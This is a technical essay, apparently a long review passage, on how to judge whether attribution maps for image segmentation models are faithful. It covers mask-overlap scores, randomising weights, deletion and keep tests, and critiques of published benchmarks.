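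A poor score could also mean that the explanation itself is poor, so they tested their interpretation by lowering the strongest half of the similarity scores inside the mask. Accuracy fell by 31% and 24% in the two models with the separate decoder, and by 58% and 83% in two models that rely on matching, which supports their interpretation. The contrast did not appear when they lowered only the top 1% of scores, where accuracy fell by 10.5% in one of the matching models and by less than 3% in the other three models.

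A promptable model's output depends on the prompt as well as the image. *Prompt Engineering in Segment Anything Model* (2025), a survey, reports that the model's precision is closely tied to the design and quality of its prompts. Moving a click from the cyclist's jacket to her bicycle may change the outline even if the image stays the same. Grid occlusion and RISE can still produce a map, because they need only the model's inputs and outputs, but the map holds only for the prompt used. An evaluator should keep the prompt fixed across the altered images and report it with the map.

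## What visual judgement and agreement with object masks can show

Two recent medical papers use the appearance of attribution maps as evidence about a model. Asare, Nguyen and Bagci (2025), in *Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis*, trained a U-Net to outline polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. On 1,000 colonoscopy images, its masks matched the experts' annotations with a mean Dice score of 0.89. They then computed Grad-CAM maps for the summed logits over each predicted mask and inspected them. They report that the network "focuses strictly on the polyp region" and ignores the surrounding folds and artifacts. They did not test this by altering the folds or artifacts and checking whether the predictions changed.

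Asare and colleagues compute their maps from the final decoder features, so each heatmap, like other Seg-Grad-CAM maps from the last layer, is a rescaled copy of the model's output. It would be bright over the polyp even if the model had used a nearby reflection to find the polyp. They also say they chose this set-up to ensure that the map highlights the polyp "rather than background artifacts". If the method is designed to keep the background dark, a dark background isn't evidence that the model ignores the background.

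Taremi, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model*, segment gliomas, a type of brain tumour, in MRI scans taken before and after treatment. They wanted to know whether the model relies on reasonable anatomical evidence or on spurious correlations. They drew Grad-CAM maps for each of four classes, including the cavity that surgery leaves behind, at three layers from the bottleneck to the last decoder block. Including the bottleneck improves on the polyp paper. They conclude that the model focuses on diagnostically relevant tumour regions, but they too based this only on looking at the maps.

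Part of that focus comes from the set-up. A first network locates the tumour and crops the scan to patches around it, each covering 29% of the scan's volume, so even a random map would put much of its heat near the tumour. Spurious cues can also lie inside the patch. Taremi and colleagues point out that surgical cavities and dead tumour tissue look alike on MRI. The model might tell them apart by the cavity itself or by the tissue around it, and a map that highlights the cavity does not rule out either.

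### Scoring agreement with a mask

Researchers can also measure plausibility by comparing the map with a person's annotation. The simplest measure is the pointing game, which gives a map 1 if its hottest pixel lies inside the annotated mask and 0 otherwise. Two other measures use more of the map:

$$\text{share of heat}=\frac{\sum_{i\in G}A_i}{\sum_i A_i},\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{|H\cap G|}{|H\cup G|}$$

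Here $A_i$ is the heat at pixel $i$ (zero or more), $G$ is the annotated mask, and $H$ is the set of pixels with heat above a chosen cutoff. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area $G$ and $H$ share divided by the area they cover together.

A small change to a score's formula can change what the score measures. In *SegClarity*, Brini, Rahal and colleagues (2025) evaluate maps for models that segment medieval manuscripts into text, decorations and background. They describe one of their measures, the content heatmap, as the proportion of heat inside the mask, but their formula divides by the mask's area instead of the total heat. Heat outside the mask therefore has no effect on the score. They demonstrate this with a forged map that differs from the original only outside the target and gets the same score.

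Their remedy is the Attribution Concordance Score (ACS), which also uses negative heat, meaning evidence against the class. Positive heat inside the mask counts as true positive (TP), positive heat outside as false positive (FP), and the size of any negative heat inside as false negative (FN). The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$P=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad R=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{ACS}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

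Expert ratings use a person's judgement instead of a formula. In the protocol of Brini and colleagues, a map gets the top rating if its positive heat lies on the pixels of the class, the middle rating if it misses some of those pixels or also highlights one other class, and the bottom rating if it misses the class. None of the researchers rated the maps.

### What a mask copy scores

Suppose an image has 100 pixels, and an annotator marks 20 of them as the cyclist. An accurate model also labels 20 pixels as the cyclist, 19 of them correctly. The table compares three maps for this image. The first, the mask copy, is 1 at each of the model's 20 pixels and 0 elsewhere. The second has a single bright pixel on the cyclist. The third is for a model that depends on the painted symbol beside her. This map correctly places 90% of its heat on the symbol and spreads the rest over her body.

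| Map | Pointing game | Share of heat | IoU | ACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask copy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| One bright pixel | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Map of the painted symbol | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.18 |

The 20 pixels in the mask copy tie for the highest attribution, so its pointing-game score is an average over random choices among them, and 19 of the 20 lie inside the annotation. The IoU of the third map assumes a cutoff that keeps only the symbol.

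The mask copy scores almost perfectly, although it was made without examining how the model works. The only map known to be faithful comes last on every measure. The single bright pixel gets a perfect ACS because ACS, unlike an ordinary F1 score for segmentation, doesn't count pixels without heat as missed.

In general, if an attribution map copies the model's predicted mask, the share of its heat inside the annotated object equals the model's precision, and its IoU with the annotation equals the model's own IoU. The polyp model has a precision of 0.91 and a mean IoU of 0.80, so a mask copy would get about those scores. If the evaluator compared the copy with the predicted mask instead of the annotation, it would score 1 on every measure. An expert following the manuscript protocol would also give it the top rating.

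A map that scores higher on these measures than a copy of the predicted mask would also be a strange goal. It would agree with the annotation better than the prediction does, even though its purpose is to explain the prediction. A high score therefore mainly indicates that the model segments well and that the map resembles its output.

### Visual and numerical checks in SegClarity

Brini and colleagues combine these measures with visual inspection and a measure called infidelity, which does test influence. They cover small square patches of the target class and compare the actual change in the model's output with the change the map predicts:

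$$\text{Infid}=\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\Big[\big(\delta\cdot\phi(x)-(f(x)-f(x-\delta))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the map, $\delta$ is what the patch removes from the image $x$, and $f$ is the model's output for the class. If the map predicts a drop of 0.5 and the output falls by 0.3, the squared error is 0.04, and a lower error is better.

Because the patches cover only pixels of the target class, infidelity cannot show whether the model depends on context. A blank map, which predicts no change anywhere, also scores very well if the patches barely affect the output. If the output drops by 0.02, the map's squared error is only 0.0004.

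The researchers compared two U-Nets, one with 31 million parameters and one with fewer than 17,000. They conclude that the large network gives more plausible maps, with a higher ACS, and the small one more faithful maps, with lower infidelity. If that holds, choosing a network by how its maps look would mean choosing the less faithful maps. The result is less clear without the background class. The small network then does better with Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT (which compares activations with those for a reference input), while the large one does better with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and the product of gradient and input.

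For all four methods, infidelity and ACS were best in the layers near the output. Brini and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations improve as the decoder combines abstract features with fine detail. But the maps also look more like the output in later layers, which could explain the rise in ACS just as well. They warn against relying only on the final layer. On one set of manuscripts, the small network's final map looked almost perfect for the main text, while maps from earlier layers highlighted the page borders. They suspect that the borders affect the predictions, and could test this by replacing the borders and rerunning the model.

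They also measured how closely each score matched the expert ratings. ACS was closest for every attribution method on one set of manuscripts, but on the other set the closest score depended on the method. These results are useful for anyone who wants to replace expert ratings with a formula, but they don't test faithfulness, because the experts were rating whether the heat lay on the right class.

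Appearance also influenced their verdict on RISE. They say it "failed to produce meaningful attributions" on manuscripts, while gradient methods gave precise maps that followed the text. RISE may well be too coarse for handwriting, since its masks cover many letters at once. But a map that follows the text closely does not necessarily identify what the model uses more accurately.

### Randomising the weights

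A precise outline in an attribution map can come mostly from the image rather than the trained model. To detect this, researchers replace the model's weights with random numbers and recompute the map. If the map barely changes, it cannot depend much on what the model learned.

Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), randomising the layers one by one from the output down. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed when the upper layers became random. Guided backpropagation passes only positive gradients back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by a Grad-CAM map.

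Brini and colleagues use Guided Grad-CAM for their maps at the level of input pixels and count it among the methods that gave coherent results on manuscripts. The edges of the letters may account for some of that coherence. Randomising the weights of their U-Nets would help to test this.

When a map is the product of gradient and input, a bright object on a black background keeps its outline even if the network is random, because black pixels have the value 0 and the product there is 0 whatever the weights are. This also limits what a failed test can prove. If the object is the only thing in the image, a trained model that depends on it may have a map similar to the random network's.

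Passing the test proves even less in segmentation. Random weights ruin the predicted mask, so a map that copies the mask changes completely and passes easily. A map from the last layer does too. The test can expose a map that has little to do with the model, but it cannot distinguish an explanation from a copy of the output.

### Robust models and tidier maps

Changing the model can also make its maps look better. Nielsen and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which adversarial training (training a model on images altered to fool it) led to more plausible maps. A likely reason is that this training makes the model less sensitive to faint pixel patterns that people cannot see. The gradient then contains less of this apparent noise, and more of it follows visible shapes. In that case, the tidier map could be faithful to the retrained model, but it would not help anyone understand the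 original one.

Nielsen and colleagues tested whether robust image classifiers have more faithful maps. They compared an ordinary network with one trained on noisy images and a Bayesian network, which uses a probability distribution for its weights instead of fixed numbers. They did not include adversarially trained models. Their test, EvalAttAI, repeatedly adds a faint copy of the attribution map to the image and records how quickly the model's accuracy falls. A faster fall counts as greater faithfulness. Across four sets of images and six attribution methods, neither kind of robust model consistently had more faithful maps, though the Bayesian network did best with the plain gradient.

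Only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, consistently beat random noise. EvalAttAI probably favours them, because it measures the effect of small changes to the image, as the gradient does. A robust model should also lose less accuracy under any small change, so the researchers try to correct for this by dividing each result by the one for random noise. The experiments give no reason to assume that a robust model's better-looking maps are more faithful, but they leave the question open for adversarially trained models.

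### The case for plausibility

Some processing to make attribution maps readable is legitimate, because people cannot use an explanation they cannot read. A radiologist would learn very little from a perfectly faithful map made up of thousands of scattered pixels. One example of such processing is the scaling chosen by Brini and colleagues, which keeps neutral pixels neutral and makes weak negative values visible. The map is easier to read, but weak evidence against the class looks stronger than it is.

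An implausible map can also lead to a useful discovery. *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, a 2025 position paper by Somani and Prasad, describes maps for bird classifiers that highlight the perch or the foliage behind the bird, and cites medical maps that highlight bubbles and ruler marks. Someone has to judge such a map implausible before thinking to remove the ruler and run the model again.

For some purposes, people want the object's outline. Drawing masks by hand is expensive, so engineers sometimes train a classifier with image labels such as "bird" and use its attribution maps as rough masks for training a segmentation model. This is called weakly supervised segmentation. Comparing a map with an object mask makes sense here because the map has to serve as one.

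Somani and Prasad argue that a faithful map can be a poor training label for a segmentation model. A classifier may recognise a bird by its belly alone. A faithful map would then highlight only the belly, and a segmentation model trained on it would learn that the head and wings are background. If the classifier recognises boats by the water around them, the segmentation model may learn to label water as boat.

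Somani and Prasad compared maps from nine attribution methods with object masks, using the same classifier throughout. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, Grad-CAM reached an IoU of 0.70 and occlusion only 0.44. Grad-CAM is therefore the better choice for someone who needs rough masks. But IoU doesn't measure how well a map reflects the classifier, and occlusion at least measures how the classifier's output changes when parts of the image are covered. Somani and Prasad note that poor overlap can mean either a flawed method or a faithful map of a biased model.

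They then combined several maps and used the result to prompt the Segment Anything Model 2 (SAM 2). The masks reached a mean IoU of 78.4% on Pascal VOC, close to the 79.4% of a model trained on full annotations. They credit this largely to SAM 2's ability to correct and extend rough cues. Combining the maps also added at least five percentage points over the best single method. Good final masks are therefore weak evidence that the original maps were good, even as outlines of the objects.

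Engineers could train the classifier so that its maps cover whole objects. Somani and Prasad object that this changes how the classifier makes predictions, so the new map explains a different model. Fernando and colleagues' forest-mapping network shows the risk, because training its attention to match the annotations produced a map that looked convincing but was worse than chance at finding influential patches.

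Somani and Prasad's argument that faithfulness and good outlines can conflict is sound, but their measurements show only that many maps are poor outlines. They report no deletion results to show that those maps are faithful. They also suggest treating agreement between different methods as a sign of stable evidence. That seems reasonable as a rough filter, although methods can agree because they share a weakness, such as a coarse internal grid.

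### Which claims a plausible map can support

A plausible map is often weak evidence that a model works as intended, but an implausible one can be a strong reason to investigate. In an invented example, one segmentation model in five relies on a shortcut, such as a ruler mark, and an attribution method gives plausible maps for 95% of the sound models and 80% of those with a shortcut. A plausible map then lowers the probability of a shortcut from 20% to about 17%, while an implausible map raises it to 50%. A similar imbalance arises whenever most models with a shortcut also get plausible maps. If the method gives plausible maps equally often for both kinds of model, as it might if it just copied the model's output, a plausible map leaves the probability at 20%.

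Visual judgement and mask scores can show that an attribution map is readable, that the pixels it highlights lie on the annotated object, or that it would make a usable rough mask. They can also identify regions worth testing. They cannot show that the prediction depends on the highlighted pixels, that the model ignores the rest of the image, or that one attribution method is more faithful than another.

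Asare and colleagues can therefore say that their heatmaps overlap with the polyps. To show that the model does not use the surrounding folds, they would have to alter the folds and measure how much the region score changes.

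## Deleting the highlighted pixels inside the target region

A deletion test replaces the pixels that an attribution map ranks highest, runs the model again and measures how far the region score falls. If the prediction depends on those pixels, the score should fall a lot. Nielsen and colleagues call deletion the most widely used faithfulness test for attribution maps. Sakib and colleagues designed a variant for segmentation that ranks and replaces only pixels inside the target region.

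### Target deletion drop

Their measure, the target deletion drop (TDD), takes five steps:

1. Run the model on the original image and compute the region score.
2. Rank the pixels inside $M$ by their attribution values and select the top 20%.
3. Replace the selected pixels with a mean value.
4. Run the model on the altered image and compute the region score over the same $M$.
5. Divide the fall in the score by the original score.

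$$\text{TDD}=\frac{s_c(x,M)-s_c(x',M)}{s_c(x,M)}$$

Here $x'$ is the altered image. Suppose the cyclist's region score falls from 0.80 to 0.44 when the evaluator replaces the top fifth of her pixels. The TDD is then (0.80 − 0.44) / 0.80 = 0.45. The division puts confident and less confident predictions on the same scale, so a fall from 0.40 to 0.22 would also give 0.45.

A TDD of 0.45 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because replacing any fifth of an object's pixels damages the segmentation somewhat. If replacing the same number of randomly chosen pixels inside $M$ gives a TDD of 0.36, only 0.09 of the 0.45 is due to the map's ranking of pixels.

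Even a model that labels each pixel from its colour alone has a TDD above zero. Suppose it is equally confident across the object and gives a replaced pixel a probability of zero. Replacing any 20% of the pixels then removes 20% of the score, so every ranking gets a TDD of 0.20. If replacing random pixels gives a TDD of 0.36, the replacements must also be damaging predictions for the pixels around them.

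For a fairer comparison, evaluators should replace random patches about the same size as the holes the map produces, rather than single random pixels. Replacing 20% of an object's pixels independently puts at least one replaced pixel in 87% of the 3 by 3 pixel windows (1 − 0.8⁹). A single square hole of 45 by 45 pixels in an object of 100 by 100 also removes about 20% of the pixels, but touches only about 22% of the windows. Scattered pixels could therefore do more damage than a compact patch of important ones, and a good map might score worse than random deletion.

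TDD also uses a single cutoff. The order of pixels within the top 20% doesn't affect the score, so a map that ranks the crucial pixels first can tie with one that ranks them just inside the cutoff. *READ* (2026), which evaluates attribution maps for video models, repeats its deletion test at 14 fractions, from one sixteenth to fourteen sixteenths of the input. Each fraction added to TDD would take one extra model run.

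### The benchmark of Sakib and colleagues

Sakib and colleagues used TDD to compare four attribution methods on two sets of photographs, Pascal VOC 2012 and the Semantic Boundaries Dataset (SBD). They resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels. They applied the methods to three pretrained networks. DeepLabV3 and FCN are built on the image network ResNet-50, and LRASPP is built on the smaller MobileNetV3.

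The methods were a pooled gradient map (Seg-Grad-CAM), the elementwise gradient map, occlusion on a 14 by 14 grid, and Dual-Evidence Attribution. Besides TDD, the benchmark measured insertion gain, stability, runtime, and the effect of replacing pixels outside the target region.

The VOC results come from six runs, two for each network with different random seeds. SBD has the same six, three extra runs, and two more in which the researchers changed the fusion weights and the grid of Dual-Evidence Attribution on DeepLabV3. Every run counts equally in the averages, so the SBD average for Dual-Evidence Attribution mixes several versions of the method, and DeepLabV3 may count more than the other networks.

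Occlusion had the highest TDD overall. Dual-Evidence Attribution came second and beat the elementwise gradient map in all 11 SBD runs and all six VOC runs. It also beat the pooled gradient map in every run that compared the two, nine on SBD and six on VOC.

The 11 wins out of 11 are not independent, because the networks were already trained and two seeds of DeepLabV3 test the same weights. If each run were an independent coin flip, 11 straight wins would happen about once in 2,000 attempts. Counting each network once leaves three wins out of three, which would happen by luck one time in eight. The second dataset adds less than it seems to, because the photographs in SBD come from Pascal VOC. In a win count, a lead of 0.001 also counts the same as a lead of 0.2.

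Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that they report only the variation between runs, without formal significance tests, and ask readers to treat the results as strong trends. They have released their results for every image, so anyone could compare two methods image by image and calculate how certain the difference is for these three networks. Testing more images would not show whether the difference holds for other networks.

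The benchmark does not include a random ranking either. Without one, the reader can tell that one map ranks an object's pixels better than another, but not how much of any TDD comes from the ranking. The weaker gradient map could be anywhere from no better than chance to well above it.

### The order reverses on insertion

The insertion test works in the opposite direction. Sakib and colleagues start from an image filled with the mean value, put back the top 20% of the pixels in $M$ and measure the gain. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across runs, with the highest SBD gain first.

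| Method | Gain on SBD | Gain on VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled gradient map | 0.281 ± 0.196 | 0.123 ± 0.094 |
| Elementwise gradient map | 0.226 ± 0.199 | 0.060 ± 0.009 |
| Dual-Evidence Attribution | 0.114 ± 0.047 | 0.074 ± 0.017 |
| Occlusion | 0.097 ± 0.037 | 0.031 ± 0.013 |

Occlusion is the best method on deletion but the worst on insertion for both datasets. The reversal is less consistent for Dual-Evidence Attribution, which scores below both gradient maps on SBD, with about half the gain of the elementwise map, but above the elementwise map on VOC.

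The standard deviations on SBD are large. For the elementwise map, the standard deviation is almost as large as the mean, so the gain must have been tiny in some runs and considerable in others. Much of this variation may come from differences between the networks, which would affect all the methods at once. The paper reports no win counts for insertion, so it's unclear how often the pooled map beat the elementwise map in the same run.

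Sakib and colleagues say that insertion tends to favour broader maps, so they treat it as a complementary diagnostic rather than the sole criterion for ranking methods. That preference could justify the decision, since pixels spread across an object may reveal its shape even if none of them is crucial. However, the benchmark doesn't measure how widely the selected pixels are spread. The decision also gives less weight to the measure on which their own method does worse on one of the two datasets. Deletion and insertion measure different things, so their results can disagree and both be correct.

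### Why a useless map can be stable

Sakib and colleagues measure stability by adding a little noise to the image, changing its brightness or contrast, blurring it or flipping it horizontally. They recompute the map after each change and correlate it with the original. The elementwise gradient map was the most stable and occlusion the least, with Dual-Evidence Attribution in between. They describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and stability that visual evaluation does not show.

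Stability is desirable only if the map depends on the model. A program that ignores the image and always draws the same bright spot in the centre would get a correlation of 1, because noise, blur, brightness changes and horizontal flips all leave the spot unchanged. (A map with the same value at every pixel would be just as stable, but its correlation would be undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero.) *READ* uses a centre map and a random map as controls. Neither depends on the model's weights or the target class, so neither changes when researchers randomise the weights or choose another class.

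A correlation over the whole map can also miss changes that matter for TDD. For example, an object might cover 20 pixels of a 100-pixel image, with a map that is 0 outside the object, 1.0 on ten of its pixels and 0.8 on the other ten. If slight noise makes the two groups swap values, the correlation between the maps is still about 0.97, because both separate the object from the background in the same way. But the ranking inside the object has reversed, so TDD, which replaces the top 20% of the object's pixels, would now replace four entirely different ones.

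Occlusion may be less stable because each cell's value is a difference between two region scores, and many of these differences are close to zero. Slight noise can then change the order of the cells even if the model's behaviour barely changes. Alternatively, the noise may change what the model depends on, in which case a faithful map should change too. Reporting how much the region score changed under the same noise would help distinguish between these explanations.

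Mastroianni and Sager-Müller (2024) used an even weaker measure of stability in *Validation of ML Models from the Field of XAI for Computer Vision*. They computed maps of cars and people in a street scene with four methods and recorded how much each map's average value changed when they altered the image's brightness. The method they call Saliency, which uses the plain gradient, was the most stable. Its average changed by 0.005, compared with 0.043 for cars and 0.022 for people with Grad-CAM. But the average doesn't depend on location, so it would stay the same even if all the heat moved from a car to the sky.

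Saliency also scored 0.001 out of 1 for placing high values on the annotated cars and 0.003 for people. Mastroianni and Sager-Müller dropped it because its heatmap was hard to interpret, and recommended Grad-CAM partly because its heatmap was easier to read. They ran no deletion test. Saliency's map may have been unfaithful, or it may have marked a few influential pixels that a person would not notice. Their cutoff makes it hard to tell which, because it keeps only values from 0.8 to 1, and a map with a few extreme peaks has very few values in that range. TDD avoids that problem by always taking the same share of the object's pixels.

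### What occlusion costs

The elementwise gradient map was also the fastest in the benchmark of Sakib and colleagues. They describe Dual-Evidence Attribution as much slower, because computing the occlusion map takes most of the time, but give no figures. Mastroianni and Sager-Müller report runtimes for images of 512 by 256 pixels. Grad-CAM took 4 seconds, Saliency 18, feature ablation 117 and LIME 144. Feature ablation switches parts of the input off and records the change, while LIME repeatedly removes different regions of the image.

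The gap depends on the network and the hardware. Fernando and colleagues measured 9.7 milliseconds for one prediction of their small forest-mapping transformer on a graphics processor, and 39 milliseconds for an attention map with gradients. A 14 by 14 occlusion map needs 197 runs. At 9.7 milliseconds each, they would take about 1.9 seconds one after another, nearly 50 times as long as the attention map. Processing several altered images at once would shorten this.

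Two seconds per map is acceptable for an engineer investigating a handful of failures, but probably not for software that has to explain every frame of a video. The deletion test adds little computation in either case, because it takes only one more run of the model for each map.

### Grading occlusion by occlusion

Occlusion has an advantage in a deletion test, because its map consists of falls in the region score, the same quantity that TDD measures.

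Suppose the target region consists of five grid cells, and the original score is 0.80. Covering the cells one at a time lowers the score by 0.25, 0.10, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02. The top 20% of the region is one cell, and the map ranks the cell with the drop of 0.25 first. TDD covers that cell again and, if it uses the same replacement, repeats a measurement already in the map and gets the same drop of 0.25. The TDD is 0.31, and no map that selects a different whole cell can match it.

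Larger objects make the test more informative. In an object of 10,000 pixels, the top 20% is 2,000 pixels, or about eight cells of 16 by 16. Occlusion measures the effect of each cell separately, whereas the test replaces them together. If the cells contain redundant evidence, the joint effect can be very different from the sum of the separate effects. Occlusion's lead on TDD suggests that these separate measurements are often a useful guide to the joint effect. Cells at the object's edge also cover some background, while TDD replaces only the part inside $M$.

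For small objects, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule may also decide which pixels TDD replaces. If an object has 1,000 pixels, about 2% of the image, TDD replaces 200 of them. That is less than one cell, and all pixels in a cell have the same occlusion value. Sakib and colleagues do not describe how they break ties.

It is reasonable for occlusion to win, since faithfulness is about what the prediction depends on and occlusion measures this directly. But the win is little evidence of how well its map predicts the effect of any other change. A fairer test would build the occlusion map with one grid and one replacement and grade it with others, for example by shifting the grid by half a cell and using a blur instead of the mean value. If occlusion still led, its map would have predicted the effects of changes that were not used to build it.

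The objection also applies to Dual-Evidence Attribution, which includes the occlusion map. Its 17 wins over the elementwise gradient map show that adding the results of small deletion tests to a gradient map improves its score in a larger deletion test, but not that agreement between the two kinds of evidence is valuable. An evaluator could test this by replacing the gradient part with random noise and leaving the rest of the formula unchanged. If this version also beat the elementwise map in every run, occlusion alone would explain the wins. The existing results suggest this, because occlusion without any gradients had the highest TDD.

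Other perturbation methods would benefit too. *Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models* (2026) perturbs many regions at once and estimates each region's average treatment effect, the mean change in output from perturbing it. Because it tests regions in combination, it may predict the effect of joint deletion better than single-cell occlusion does. It would also have an advantage over gradient methods if the evaluator deleted pixels in a way similar to its own perturbations.

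### Ranking inside the region or over the whole image

Many deletion tests rank all the pixels of the image together, which in segmentation rewards a mask copy. Suppose an evaluator replaces the highest-ranked pixels in the whole image, as many as the cyclist's body contains. With a mask copy, this removes her entire body, and the region score might fall from 0.80 to 0.05, a drop of 94%. For the model that depends on her bicycle, a faithful map highlights the bicycle, and the score might fall only to 0.30, a drop of 62%, so the test rates the mask copy higher.

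TDD removes this advantage by comparing pixels only with other pixels of the same object. If $M$ is the predicted mask, a copy of it gives every pixel in $M$ the value 1. Because these pixels are tied, the test has to pick 20% of them at random, and the copy scores the same as a random ranking. To do better, a map has to rank some of the object's pixels above others, such as the cyclist's arms above her jacket.

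TDD ignores context, such as the cyclist's bicycle or the painted symbol. A map with all its heat on the bicycle has only zeros over her body, so it also scores the same as a random ranking, even though it may be completely faithful to the model. Conversely, a map that ranks the pixels of her body well could get an excellent TDD even if its strongest heat is on an irrelevant van. Sakib and colleagues therefore measure the effect of pixels outside $M$ separately.

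### Annotated masks and missed objects

Sakib and colleagues use annotated masks, so a mask copy regains part of its advantage wherever the model mislabelled part of an object. Suppose an annotated object has 100 pixels, and the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 at 70 of them and 0.05 at the other 30. The region score is 0.68. Assume replacing a pixel lowers its probability to 0.05 and affects no other pixel.

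If the evaluator picks 20 pixels at random, on average 14 of them will be pixels the model had labelled correctly, and the TDD is about 0.19. A copy of the predicted mask ranks the 70 correctly labelled pixels first, so all 20 replaced pixels come from those and the TDD rises to 0.26. The copy scores higher than random selection by marking where the model was confident, which the output already shows. The same applies to maps from the last layer, which are close to the model's logits. The model's own probability map would therefore be a useful control even when the ranking stays inside $M$.

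Missed objects can also distort the average. The score after deletion cannot fall below zero, so TDD can never exceed 1, but it can fall far below zero when the original score is small. If the model almost misses an object and gives it a region score of 0.04, replacing some pixels might raise the score to 0.12, which makes the TDD −2. If four other images each have a TDD of 0.45, the mean of all five is −0.04. Sakib and colleagues mention no minimum score for including an image in the average.

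Pretrained networks can often miss objects when images differ from their training data. Mastroianni and Sager-Müller ran larger versions of DeepLabV3 and FCN on 122 street scenes from Zurich. The intersection over union was about 0.63 for cars in both networks, but only about 0.23 for people and between 0.05 and 0.06 for bicycles. In those scenes, the networks would usually have labelled most of an annotated bicycle's pixels as something else. They probably do much better on the photographs in Pascal VOC and SBD, whose 20 classes they were trained to segment.

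The segmentation tutorial for Captum, a software library of attribution methods, uses the model's prediction as the target region, summing a class's scores only over the pixels that the model assigned to that class. According to the tutorial, summing over all pixels could be misleading, because a pixel can have a high score for a class without being labelled as that class. A predicted mask also avoids most of the very small divisors in TDD, since the model assigned the class to every pixel in it. An annotated mask is still useful for explaining why the model missed part of an object, but those cases need a separate average.

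### Transformers and promptable models

All three networks in the benchmark are convolutional, so the results may not carry over to transformers, which can compensate for a missing patch with information from distant parts of the image. Fernando and colleagues ran a deletion test on SegFormer with both of the most important controls. They divided each of 766 test images into an 8 by 8 grid and replaced 6, 16 or 32 of the 64 patches, using either the mean colour or a blurred copy of the image. They ranked patches across the whole image and measured the relative fall in total forest probability over the same area.

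They chose the patches by attention, at random, or by how much annotated forest each contained. The last order, which they call forest-first, is a mask copy made from the annotation. They argue that an attention map has to beat this order, because otherwise a map trained to cover forest could succeed just by finding the forest.

Neither version of the network passed. In the ordinary SegFormer, replacing patches in order of attention did no better than choosing them at random. Replacing forest patches first did much more damage, so a copy of the mask would have looked like the better explanation. In the version trained to attend to forest, following attention did the least damage at all three sizes and with both replacements. Replacing 16 patches in forest-first order did more damage than following attention, but less than random choice.

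Forest-first deletion did better than random deletion in one network and worse in the other. The images and annotations were the same, so the shape of the holes alone cannot explain the change. The extra training seems to have altered how the network responds to deleted canopy, perhaps by making it better at filling a large gap from the surrounding forest. But the order might differ with another training run.

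The closest evidence on promptable models comes from De Marinis and colleagues, who studied few-shot segmentation models, including two that use the Segment Anything Model. They removed pixels from the annotated example images and measured how well each model still segmented a new image. The area under the deletion curve differed between models even when pixels were removed in random order, because some models segment better to begin with. They therefore warn against comparing the raw areas across models.

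They solve this by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. A random ranking should then score about zero. Inserting a random 30% of the pixels leaves the same kind of image as deleting a random 70%, so the two curves mirror each other and have the same area, as long as both tests use the same replacement. The subtraction builds the random control into the measure, but it also combines two tests that can disagree, so a method could get the same score by doing well on either one.

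De Marinis and colleagues altered the examples, so their tests don't show which pixels of the new image the Segment Anything Model needs. TDD could measure that if the evaluator kept the prompt fixed and replaced pixels in the new image. If the prompt is a click, the pixel under it may be replaced, and the click would then point at a grey patch. The score might fall because the prompt had lost its meaning, even if the replaced pixels provided no other evidence. Leaving a small area around each click untouched, for every map and for the random ranking, would reduce this problem.

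## Keeping only the highlighted pixels

A keep test is the reverse of a deletion test. It keeps only the highlighted pixels, replaces the rest of the image and measures how much of the prediction survives. Insertion is the gradual form, which starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in order of rank. Keep and deletion tests both concern the influence of the same pixels, but a map can score well on one and poorly on the other.

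### Necessary and sufficient evidence

A set of pixels is necessary for a prediction if replacing them makes the prediction fail. It is sufficient if the prediction still holds when only those pixels of the image are kept.

Suppose a model labels a car correctly if at least one of its two wheels is visible. The region score is 0.80 with one or both wheels and 0.20 with neither. Deleting one wheel doesn't change the score, as with the cyclist's wheels in the occlusion example, and keeping only one wheel preserves the label. Each wheel is therefore sufficient but not necessary. A second model might need both wheels, making each necessary but not sufficient.

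| | Score after deleting the front wheel | Score after keeping only the front wheel |
|---|---|---|
| One wheel is enough | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The model needs both wheels | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A high score counts against the map in the deletion test and in its favor in the keep test. A map that highlights the front wheel therefore fails the deletion test and passes the keep test for the first model, and the results are reversed for the second.

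Keeping a set of pixels is the same operation as deleting all the others. If the keeping and deletion tests replace removed pixels in the same way, a set is sufficient exactly when the rest of the image is not necessary.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes sensitivity from sufficiency. A pixel can have a large gradient even when other parts of the image contain the same information, so a gradient map doesn't show which pixels would be enough on their own.

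### Why deletion and insertion can rank maps differently

Suppose the first model recognises a wheel only if the whole wheel is visible. One map highlights the entire front wheel, and another highlights the upper half of each wheel, so the two maps highlight areas of equal size.

| Highlighted pixels | Score after deletion | Score after keeping |
|---|---|---|
| The whole front wheel | 0.80 | 0.80 |
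| The upper half of both wheels | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Both results are valid. The second map scores better on the deletion test because removing its pixels spoils both wheels, while the first scores better on the keep test because its pixels include one complete wheel.

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, define an explanation as a smallest set of pixels that preserves the classification when other values replace the rest of the image. Their tool, ReX, searches for an approximation to such a set. In one photograph of a starfish, they found four separate regions that were each enough for the label "starfish". The area under the insertion curve was 0.97, which is good, but the area under the deletion curve was 0.32, which looks poor. The classifier's score stayed high during deletion because many pixels had to be removed before all four regions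 were damaged. A photograph of a bison with only one important region had a deletion area of 0.10.

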